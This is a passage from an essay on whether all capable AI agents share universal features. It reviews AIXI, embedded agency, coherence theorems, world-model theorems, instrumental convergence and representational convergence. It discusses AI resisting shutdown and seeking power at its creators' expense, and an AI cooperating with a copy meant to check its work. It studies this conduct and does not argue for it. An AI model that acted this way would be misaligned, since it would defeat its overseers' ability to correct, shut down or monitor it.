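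Premise 3 matters most for prediction. People who build an agent from the ground up need only a theory of that agent, whether or not other minds work the same way. But today's developers train networks they don't understand. A theory of a better-understood kind of agent will help them only if they switch to building that kind, or if trained networks share the features the theory describes.

### Is intelligence like computation?

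Computation is the most encouraging precedent for a universal theory of intelligence. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula. It can if it also has a stack, which is like a pile of notes where only the top one can be read. With a second stack, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and enough room on the stacks. Adding a third stack does not let it calculate anything more. A machine that can carry out all these calculations is called Turing-complete, whether it is made of transistors or brass wheels.

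Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that general intelligence has a similar threshold. Any mind is smaller than the world around it, so it has to think in summaries. A chess player sees a strategy in a long series of moves, and an economist sees a market in a crowd of traders. Nobody can know in advance which summaries they will need, so a generally capable mind must be able to form and use new ones of any kind. Ruthenis thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and that all minds that have it do so in the same sense. Ruthenis adds that such minds are always directed at some goal, though the goal could be anything.

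The analogy to Turing-completeness may prove less than Ruthenis hopes. Many systems are Turing-complete, including ordinary spreadsheet software, but we can't infer from this what a particular spreadsheet is for or whether its figures are right. General intelligence could likewise be universal without helping us predict what a system will do. Premise 3 would then fail where it matters, because the universal features would not be the ones people need for alignment.

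Ruthenis also expected a sharp jump in ability at the threshold, and little useful research from systems below it. Ruthenis placed language models below the threshold and thought they only filled in templates they had already learned. On this account, a model that reads "vulpnftj = −1" can work out 3 + vulpnftj because it has learned a template with a place for unfamiliar names. But language models have since settled famous open problems in mathematics. Either they crossed the threshold without the expected jump, or original research doesn't require crossing it. Ruthenis did allow that people might fail to notice a weak general intelligence. That could reconcile the theory with these results, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

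### Studying agents without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) uses the comparison with computation to defend studying agency through mathematics, without experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that his next step should be an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, and he thinks existing models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. Because agency is substrate-independent, he thinks researchers can study it without working on any particular machine.

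People have spent their lives among agents, and Altair believes they already have the information they need for a theory of them and lack only the understanding. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation, without transistors, if they had seen an urgent need for it. Physicists worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. But Altair doesn't claim that thought alone is always enough. Nobody could have worked out chemistry that way, because everyday experience fits too many possible theories of matter.

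An anonymous critic replied that the successes are a biased sample, because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that never did. Computation may be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat formal definition. The critic also pointed out that researchers can test their ideas about agents on humans and current AI models, and questioned why a theory that applies to neither should be expected to apply to the first advanced AI.

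Another reader, aysja, listed ideas that began with thought alone, including Einstein's on relativity and Turing's on computation, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that scientists trusted theories like Einstein's only after checking them against observations. Altair clarified that he had not meant to reject all contact with reality. He said he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched it and planned to test his theory once it made strong claims, which it had not yet done after more than three years of work.

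The history of computation suggests how people might recognise a successful theory of intelligence before they can test it. By 1936 Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had defined what a step-by-step procedure can calculate in three very different ways. Mathematicians proved that the three definitions cover exactly the same functions, which is a large part of why people trust them. Nobody has proved a similar equivalence between definitions of an agent. Kosoy's definition requires long-term plans, whereas the biologist Michael Levin, according to *Properties of current AIs and some predictions*, treats agency as a matter of degree that only experiments can settle. Levin thinks people should ascribe to a system whatever amount of agency lets them predict and control it most efficiently. If he is right, a theorem about agents always leaves people to find out by experiment how well a given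 system fits the definition.

Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic to Altair, suggested that agents might resemble complex biological systems. Researchers can prove some things about such systems but have to simulate or observe much of the rest. His example of observation guiding theory was Kleiber's law, that an animal's energy use rises roughly as its mass to the power ¾. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Max Kleiber found the pattern in measurements in the 1930s, and in 1997 Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the way blood vessels branch. Biologists still argue about that explanation, but they knew what to explain from the earlier measurements.

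One of Altair's readers, Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of ideal agents, did report a test. He had predicted that language models would be fairly good at guessing the output of programs chosen at random, with short programs the most likely to be chosen. Guessing of this kind is central to AIXI. The models apparently did well without any training for the task. Wyeth calls the evidence very loose, and it concerns how models predict rather than their goals. But it shows that people can test ideas from agent foundations on current systems, as the critic had demanded.

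### How Ngo changed his mind

In a 2025 comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and was now very close to the realism he had once criticised. He also thought researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

By then Ngo was looking for what he calls a scale-free theory of intelligent agency, one that would apply to parts of a mind, whole people and large organisations alike. He proposes that capable agents are coalitions of smaller, cooperating agents. A person might have one part that devises a clever plan and another that can't follow the plan but has a strong sense that plans of this kind fail. Forcing both into a single set of concepts could lose some of what each part knows. The smallest parts do very simple jobs, such as picking up a cup within the next second. Ngo hopes that people could eventually monitor which parts of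 an AI system are active, and so catch it lying.

A coalition can behave differently from an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose one part of you wants to work this evening and another wants to rest, and each values getting its way at 1 and not getting it at 0. Under one standard rule for fair bargaining, the coalition picks the option with the highest product of the parts' expected values. Working scores 1 × 0 = 0 and resting scores 0 × 1 = 0, but tossing a coin to decide scores ½ × ½ = ¼. The coalition therefore prefers the coin toss to either outcome. An expected utility maximiser never does this, because it values the toss at the average of the two outcomes' values.

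Wyeth objected that many useful agents are not coalitions. A simple chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions, and nothing inside it negotiates. He also expected coalitions under strong pressure to perform to merge into a single agent, as the organisms that make up a Portuguese man o' war act like one jellyfish. Ngo answered that coalitions and AIXI-like agents do become alike in the limit, but only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess, which he places well beyond superintelligence. He also conceded that his idea needs much more mathematics before it counts as a theory.

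Ngo changed his mind about whether intelligence follows general laws. He changed it much less about perfect rationality, which he still considers a poor guide to any system people are likely to build soon. His change of mind is not strong evidence for premise 3, since he has not yet found the theory he is looking for, but it shows that someone can reject AIXI as a model and still expect a universal theory.

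### Realists and pluralists

Philosophers and psychologists argued over whether intelligence is one thing long before anyone worried about alignment. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace many current disputes about AI to this question. Realists, as they use the word, believe a single process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that people can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists deny all three claims and think intelligence consists of many abilities, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed.

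Realists can point to a formula. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ × V_μ(π)

where V_μ(π) is how well the agent does in environment μ and w_μ is the weight given to that environment. The result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose one animal scores 0.9 in a desert and 0.2 in a forest, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the desert has a weight of 0.6 and the forest 0.4, the totals are 0.62 and 0.50. With the weights swapped, they are 0.48 and 0.60, and the ranking reverses. Pluralists conclude that there is no fact about which animal is more intelligent. But if one system does better than another in every environment, it comes out ahead whatever the (positive) weights. An advanced AI might stand in that relation to people across most intellectual work.

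Evidence rarely settles the dispute, because each side can explain it. Realists see steady improvement across many tasks as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see it as developers getting better at the tests they have chosen. Strict pluralism is hard to reconcile with a single network that can prove theorems and write software. It also risks making the word "intelligence" too broad to explain anything, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent.

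The two views also lead to different safety work. Realists tend to look for alignment methods that apply everywhere, and hope that what works on a weaker system will carry over to a stronger one. Pluralists prefer separate safeguards for hospitals, cars and schools. Many researchers fall in between. For example, someone might believe in a single underlying process but test one ability at a time because nobody knows how to measure the whole.

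Premise 3 requires only that minds share some features that matter for directing them. It doesn't require full realism, a ranking of minds, or a single process behind everything they do. The pluralists' own example, the desert ant, suggests how features might be shared. The ant wanders in search of food and then walks straight home across featureless ground. It keeps track of where home is by combining the distances and directions it has walked. If it has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, home is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. If an experimenter moves the ant, it walks in the direction that would have been right before the move, then searches for its nest in the wrong place.

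A feature may be universal among systems that succeed at a certain task in certain surroundings, even if no single method is best everywhere. Without landmarks, an ant, a sailor and a robot all have to keep track of distance and direction to get home. Anything that reliably goes straight home under those conditions must have that information in some form, whatever it is made of, though it could manage without it in a forest full of landmarks. This counts against the pluralist view that the ant and a human navigator face different problems, which only an outside observer groups together as path planning.

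## What has been proved about all capable agents?

Supporting Premise 3 requires more results like the one about finding the way home without landmarks, which show that every system that succeeds at a task must share some feature. The shared features must also matter for directing an AI system. Researchers have proved several theorems that look promising, but each covers only agents that meet its assumptions, so its value for alignment depends on whether advanced AI will meet them.

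### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence leaves open how much weight each environment gets. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they give more weight to simpler environments, and an agent's value in each one is the total reward it can expect there, which is never more than 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ(π)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners do equally well on an even average over all possible problems. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well in only one, fairly complex environment.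 A simple program that keeps statistics on which actions led to reward scores higher.

No agent scores higher than the ideal agent AIXI, which uses these weights as its initial beliefs. This follows from the definitions, because an agent's score is its expected reward under those beliefs and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though more a definition than an algorithm. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

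K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language. For many purposes this hardly matters. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes K by at most that length, and a system that only predicts makes at most a fixed number of extra errors. There is no such limit for an agent that acts. Suppose there are just two environments. In one language, the first has a program two bits shorter than the second, which gives it four times the weight, or 0.8 against 0.2. In another language, the weights are reversed.

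| | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Agent Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can ruin AIXI's performance. They use a language that makes one peculiar environment very likely. In this environment, AIXI gets no further reward once it departs from a certain plan. Until then, the environment looks exactly like a normal one, so AIXI never gets evidence that departing would be safe. If the peculiar environment has ten times the weight of the normal ones, departing from the plan is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because only the normal ones would still give reward. AIXI will therefore stick to any plan from which it expects more reward than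 that. The plan might be to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, which is worse than guessing at random.

By the same method, one can choose a language in which an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent, some environment rewards its choices and punishes the other agent's. So an advanced AI could outperform people at everything only within some narrower set of environments, such as the ones people care about.

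Nobody has found a principled way to tell natural languages from contrived ones like these, although Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, and a defender can reply that nobody would choose such a language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Extra exploration would free AIXI from a bad plan, but AIXI would then have to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

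Even with an agreed language, we would learn little from universal intelligence about how to direct an agent, because the agent's goal comes from outside, as rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to a wide class of other utility functions, so the same reasoning method can serve almost any goal. They add that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards it was given. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions of intelligence, including this one, and prefers to define it as accurate prediction combined with the ability to benefit from it. This definition also leaves open what counts as a benefit.

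### Agents that are part of their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can change the player's brain. A real agent is "embedded", meaning it is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, and because it is made of the same materials, other things can damage, copy or alter it. AIXI cannot consider the possibility that the world contains AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself.

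Alignment often concerns how a system will respond when people try to retrain it or switch it off. A theory of agents that nobody can modify or switch off is little help in predicting that.

An agent that reasons about its own program can get even a trivial choice wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and first searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it finds a proof of this sentence: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It then takes the $5. This makes the sentence true, because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So the agent can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, it can then prove the sentence. If it searches for long enough, it finds that proof and takes the $5.

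An obvious repair for AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for some sequences of actions, this version never properly learns about a very simple environment in which each reward copies the latest action. After a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, it does learn to predict every deterministic environment. But the proof of failure lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose such a sequence itself.

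*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal embedded agents, which predict themselves as part of the universe and can correctly predict one another. Suppose two identical copies play a game in which each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Developers might welcome such cooperation in a team of AI assistants, but not between an AI and a copy meant to check its work.

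These results narrow a gap in the theory, but they still concern agents with unlimited computing power, and someone else has to supply the agents' goal.

### Do capable agents have to maximise something?

Coherence arguments are meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, because otherwise it would throw away things it values. Suppose an agent prefers juice to coffee, tea to juice and coffee to tea, and will pay a cent to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with coffee, pays a cent for juice, another for tea and a third to get the coffee back. It now has the same drink and three cents less, and a trader can repeat this until its money runs out, which philosophers call a money pump. Circular preferences can lose an agent money even without a trader. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro,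 in which someone with circular preferences about being in San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

A similar argument applies to beliefs. If an agent thinks rain is 60% likely and dry weather is also 60% likely, it will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it stays dry. It pays $1.20 in total and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

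Avoiding circles is not the same as maximising expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices between gambles fit some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
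- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The main idea of the proof is to measure every outcome against the best and worst ones, which get utilities of 1 and 0. If an agent is indifferent between a holiday and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the holiday has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us replace each prize in a complicated gamble with its equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The agent then prefers whichever option gives the highest overall chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the option's expected utility.

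In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) points out that this proof starts from the axioms and doesn't involve losing money. Other theorems people cite either concern only beliefs or assume completeness from the start. He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by its own standards.

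Thornley considers the completeness axiom the weak point. Suppose an agent can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If it still can't choose, it has a "preferential gap", which the axiom rules out.

Such an agent can give up money for nothing. Suppose it is offered the egg and a dollar now, or a later choice between the album and the egg alone. It doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, so it may wait. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then take the egg and end up a dollar short. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under that rule, once it has refused the egg and dollar, it takes the album. Thornley proves that the rule protects the agent from every money pump aimed at completeness. The rule also never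 makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, thinks ahead and has no circular preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, holds that a rational choice should not depend on options that are no longer available. That might be true of rationality, but alignment is concerned with how AI will behave, and an AI can easily remember which options it has refused. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

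Readers of the essay objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Another argument was that an AI could satisfy every axiom except in one situation that never arises. No utility function would then fit all its preferences, but this would make no practical difference. Thornley replied that the theorems don't establish even the weak claim that every agent whose preferences no utility function fits is vulnerable to loss in some situation. I think this reading of the theorems is right, though it doesn't show that the gaps in a real system would be large.

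Gaps in an agent's preferences might even be useful. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between early and late shutdown, so that they would not spend resources on preventing either.

*a simple toy coherence theorem* defends coherence arguments with a small theorem about an agent that lives in a world without chance and cares only about where things stand at the end. The proof doesn't involve trades or swindlers. Suppose the agent can move from any city to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. If staying is optimal when it starts in Paris, Paris must be at least as good for it as Rome. If staying is also optimal when it starts in Rome, Rome must be at least as good as Paris. The same holds for every pair of cities, so always staying put is optimal only if the agent values them all equally.

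The coherence result does need the restriction to final states. If utility can depend on every moment along the way, any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a robot that twitches forever. So coherence rules out some behaviour only when an agent has goals some way in the future. A commenter on *a simple toy coherence theorem* asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to be that kind of agent. Developers do train agents to finish long tasks, which is some reason to expect it, but that reason depends on current training and would not apply to every capable system.

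Even if the arguments succeeded completely, they would constrain only the form of an agent's preferences. An agent that wants to spread malaria can be as coherent as one that wants to cure it.

### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator observes the state of a system and responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a heating controller picks its setting at random, and the room is at 20°C on 90% of days and 15°C on the others. The uncertainty about the temperature is 0.47 bits. If the controller always picked the setting that gives 20°C, the uncertainty would be zero. Randomising between different outcomes never helps, so the simplest of the best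 regulators always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to responses as a model.

That is a very weak sense of "model". If one setting works in all weather, the best controller ignores the weather, and its single response still counts as a model. The regulator also observes the whole state directly, so it doesn't have to remember or infer anything. And because the theorem measures success only by predictability, a controller that always keeps the room at 35°C is as good as any other. In 2021 John Wentworth proposed a stronger version, in which the regulator must store its observations before it learns which of many goals it will serve, so it can't throw away information that any of those goals might require.

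Jonathan Richens and colleagues also relied on a variety of goals in *General agents need world models* (2025). They assume a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and in which it can get from any state to any other. The chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent accepts goals with up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the garage". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Someone who can see how the agent responds to these goals can then work out the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

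√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the bound is 0.1 for goals with 51 steps and 0.01 for goals with 5,001 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often as possible, the bound for 51 steps rises to 0.14.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and the experimenter wants to know whether the agent's behaviour reflects this. The experimenter gives it an either-or goal: turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 25 presses, or turn right first and have it open more than k times. The agent's first turn shows which result it is pursuing, so the experimenter doesn't have to inspect the agent's internals or watch the door. When k is 17, "more than 17" is slightly more likely, at 51%. When k is 18, "at most 18" is more likely, at 66%. A perfect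 agent therefore switches from right to left between 17 and 18, which gives an estimate of 17.5/25, or 0.70.

Richens and colleagues tried this on agents trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The models they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The theorem gives no guarantee for agents that fail completely at some goals, but the method still worked well when such agents did well on average. They proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals.

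A sceptic could say that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. An agent that does well at every possible goal must do well at strange bets about how often doors open, and it can do that only if its behaviour reflects the odds. A useful agent might be excellent at the tasks people give it and hopeless at such bets. The theorem is also limited to showing that an observer can recover a model from the agent's behaviour. An agent that was just an enormous table of responses could satisfy the theorem, even if no part of it looked like a model.

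In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an ideal agent that predicts only its own future reward for each available action, and never what its environment will do. It usually picks the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acts at random. They proved that its performance eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided that the predictors it starts with include a correct one. This does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about agents that can pursue many different goals, but it means that interpretability researchers can't assume that every capable agent has a separate component for modelling the world.

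The result of Richens and colleagues is more encouraging for alignment than it may first appear. Watching the medical AI pursue one goal could not show whether it had internal model A or B, but an observer who can give an agent many goals learns much more. However, the guarantee covers only the world in which the agent is competent, and the extracted model describes that world, not the agent's aims, so an experimenter could extract identical models from two agents that use them for opposite purposes.

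### Do most goals favour gaining power?

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being unplugged. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this to instrumental convergence, the claim that some things are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Their examples include staying intact, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources and information. All of these are forms of power or ways to get it.

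Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized and proved part of this claim in 2021. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to shutdown and the other to a room from which it can reach any of three other outcomes. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 75% chance that it picks the second door. With 99 outcomes behind that door, the chance is 99%. The general proof works by swapping outcomes. If a goal favours the door with fewer outcomes, exchanging its favourite with an outcome behind the other door produces a goal that favours that other door. So at least as many goals favour the door with more outcomes.

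The theorems assume an optimal agent in a world with a finite number of states and rewards that depend on those states. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the argument to many agents that are not optimal. But developers don't pick goals at random. If they train a system to accept shutdown, the share of all possible goals that favour resisting it may be irrelevant. That share also depends on which outcomes people count as distinct. If an agent cares about what happens in the world after its shutdown, then shutdown also leads to many different outcomes.

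Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes two philosophers' doubts about the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. Thorstad argues that the existing theorems don't show what people think they show. Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea, using a more general model in which an agent works through a finite tree of choices and chance events and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he treats the utility function as random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

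In this model, power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions of power, but Tarsney proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. For example, suppose one option gives outcome A for certain and another gives B or C on the toss of a coin. If agents typically love one of the three outcomes and care nothing for the others, two-thirds of them will prefer the coin toss, because it gives them a chance at the outcome they love. If they typically hate one outcome and like the other two equally, two-thirds will prefer A. Without information about the agent's goals, nobody can predict which option it will prefer.

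The prediction gets stronger as the available power increases. An agent that could bring about any outcome could get the one it most wanted, so no other option would be better for any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A theorem is also useful here because developers can't safely test how an agent would behave with that much power.

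It still does not show that advanced AI will seek power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he is sceptical of the coherence arguments for that assumption. The case for danger also requires that developers cannot be confident they have trained the tendency away, and he is unsure whether that will be true. But the theorems do give people who direct an AI system good reason not to assume that a harmless goal will lead to harmless behaviour.

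### Knowledge and wants

These results differ in whether they constrain what an agent knows or what it wants.

| Result | What the agent knows | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence and AIXI | An ideal way to learn, which depends on a choice of language | Any goal |
| Betting arguments | Beliefs that obey the laws of probability | No constraint |
| Money pumps | No constraint | No circular preferences, but any final goal |
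| World-model theorem | Accurate odds for its surroundings, if it can pursue many long goals there | No constraint |
| Instrumental convergence | No constraint | Often power as a means, but any final goal |

The constraints on knowledge are stronger than those on final goals because two agents in the same surroundings face the same facts, and both do worse if they get those facts wrong. Nothing similar makes their final goals converge. They may want some of the same resources, but that could make them rivals.

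Premise 3 is therefore better supported for beliefs than for goals, although goals are what people most need to know about when they direct an AI system. Shared knowledge could still help if developers could use it to specify a goal, for example by referring to a concept of a human being that every capable system has. The world-model theorem doesn't show that capable systems share such concepts, because it assumes a list of states that the researchers chose, whereas a real agent has to divide up the world for itself. Two agents could predict the same events equally well using quite different concepts. Researchers who work on natural latents, a proposed mathematical account of shared concepts, are trying to prove when this cannot happen.

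## Do different learning systems arrive at the same concepts?

Experiments can test for shared concepts where proofs are missing. Researchers take two separately trained systems and check whether both treat the same things as similar. If premise 3 is right, capable systems with different designs, training and senses should divide up the world in much the same way, at least where that matters for directing them.

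### Comparing two networks

When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. This list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Comparing two networks' lists number by number doesn't work, because one layer may have 768 neurons and another 4,096. Even two networks of the same design usually put the same information in different neurons if they start from different random weights.

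Researchers therefore compare which inputs each network places close together. Suppose an image network processes six pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each picture, researchers find the two other pictures that the image network places nearest to it, and the two other captions that the language model places nearest to its caption.

| Picture | Nearest two, image network | Nearest two, language model | Shared |
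|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Cat, dog | 2 |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, tennis ball | 1 |
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 2 |
| Tennis ball | Lemon, school bus | Dog, cat | 0 |
| Lemon | Tennis ball, school bus | School bus, tennis ball | 2 |
| School bus | Tennis ball, lemon | Lemon, tennis ball | 2 |

The networks share 9 neighbours out of 12, an overlap of 0.75. Two unrelated networks would score 2/5, or 0.4, on average. Every mismatch involves the tennis ball, which looks like a lemon but turns up in sentences about dogs. The lemon and the school bus are neighbours in both networks only because this small set has nothing closer to either.

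Papers on this subject call such agreement "representational alignment". It has nothing to do with whether a system does what people intend.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on pictures or text are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both. The paper treats pictures and text as shadows of the same events, by analogy with Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects.

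In their first experiment, they compared 78 vision models by how far the models agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested every model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's score. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another more closely than weak models did. The sample was less diverse than its size suggests, because 61 of the 78 models belonged to one family of designs, ResNet.

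The second, harder experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

But the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each picture's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. Part of the gap arises because a short caption omits most of what a picture shows, and more detailed captions raised the scores.

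They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, such a network ends up measuring the similarity of observations a and b by

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

up to a constant. Here P(a, b) is the chance of finding the two together, and P(a) and P(b) are the chances of finding each one. If red and orange each fill 10% of an image, chance would put them side by side in 1% of pairs of neighbouring pixels. If the real figure is 4%, the similarity is log 4. In an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures as for text, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities.

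Colours come fairly close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues made one colour map from how often colours appear near each other in photographs, and others from how language models represent colour words. The maps roughly matched each other and the way people perceive colours. The proof doesn't cover the usual case, in which one picture can have many captions and one caption can fit many pictures.

### How much of the agreement survives closer tests?

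*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons large networks can look alike without having learned the same things. Some similarity scores rise when networks use more numbers to represent each input, even if the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, so the best match among them tends to be higher by chance.

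Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they belong to the wrong pictures, and then repeat the whole comparison many times. This gives a threshold that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if that is negative. An observed score of 0.40 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.14 if it is 0.30.

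Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure compares all the similarities in a dataset at once. The correction lowered its correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

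That measure has its own weakness, which the lemon and the school bus illustrate. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures and captions instead of 1,024. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. With more to choose from, each network found closer neighbours, but the vision model's neighbours resembled the original in different ways from the language model's. For a picture of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption naming the same make.

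Agreement stayed much higher between networks trained on the same kind of data, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language networks stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items. So vision and language networks agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. The trend Huh and colleagues had found also levelled off, with recent language models that did better on reasoning tests not correspondingly closer to vision models.

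*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argued that these studies conflict partly because some used stricter tests than others. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so models must agree on finer distinctions to pick the same ten. This explains at least part of the drop in agreement. But it does little to support the original hypothesis, because pairs of language models passed the same stricter test far more often.

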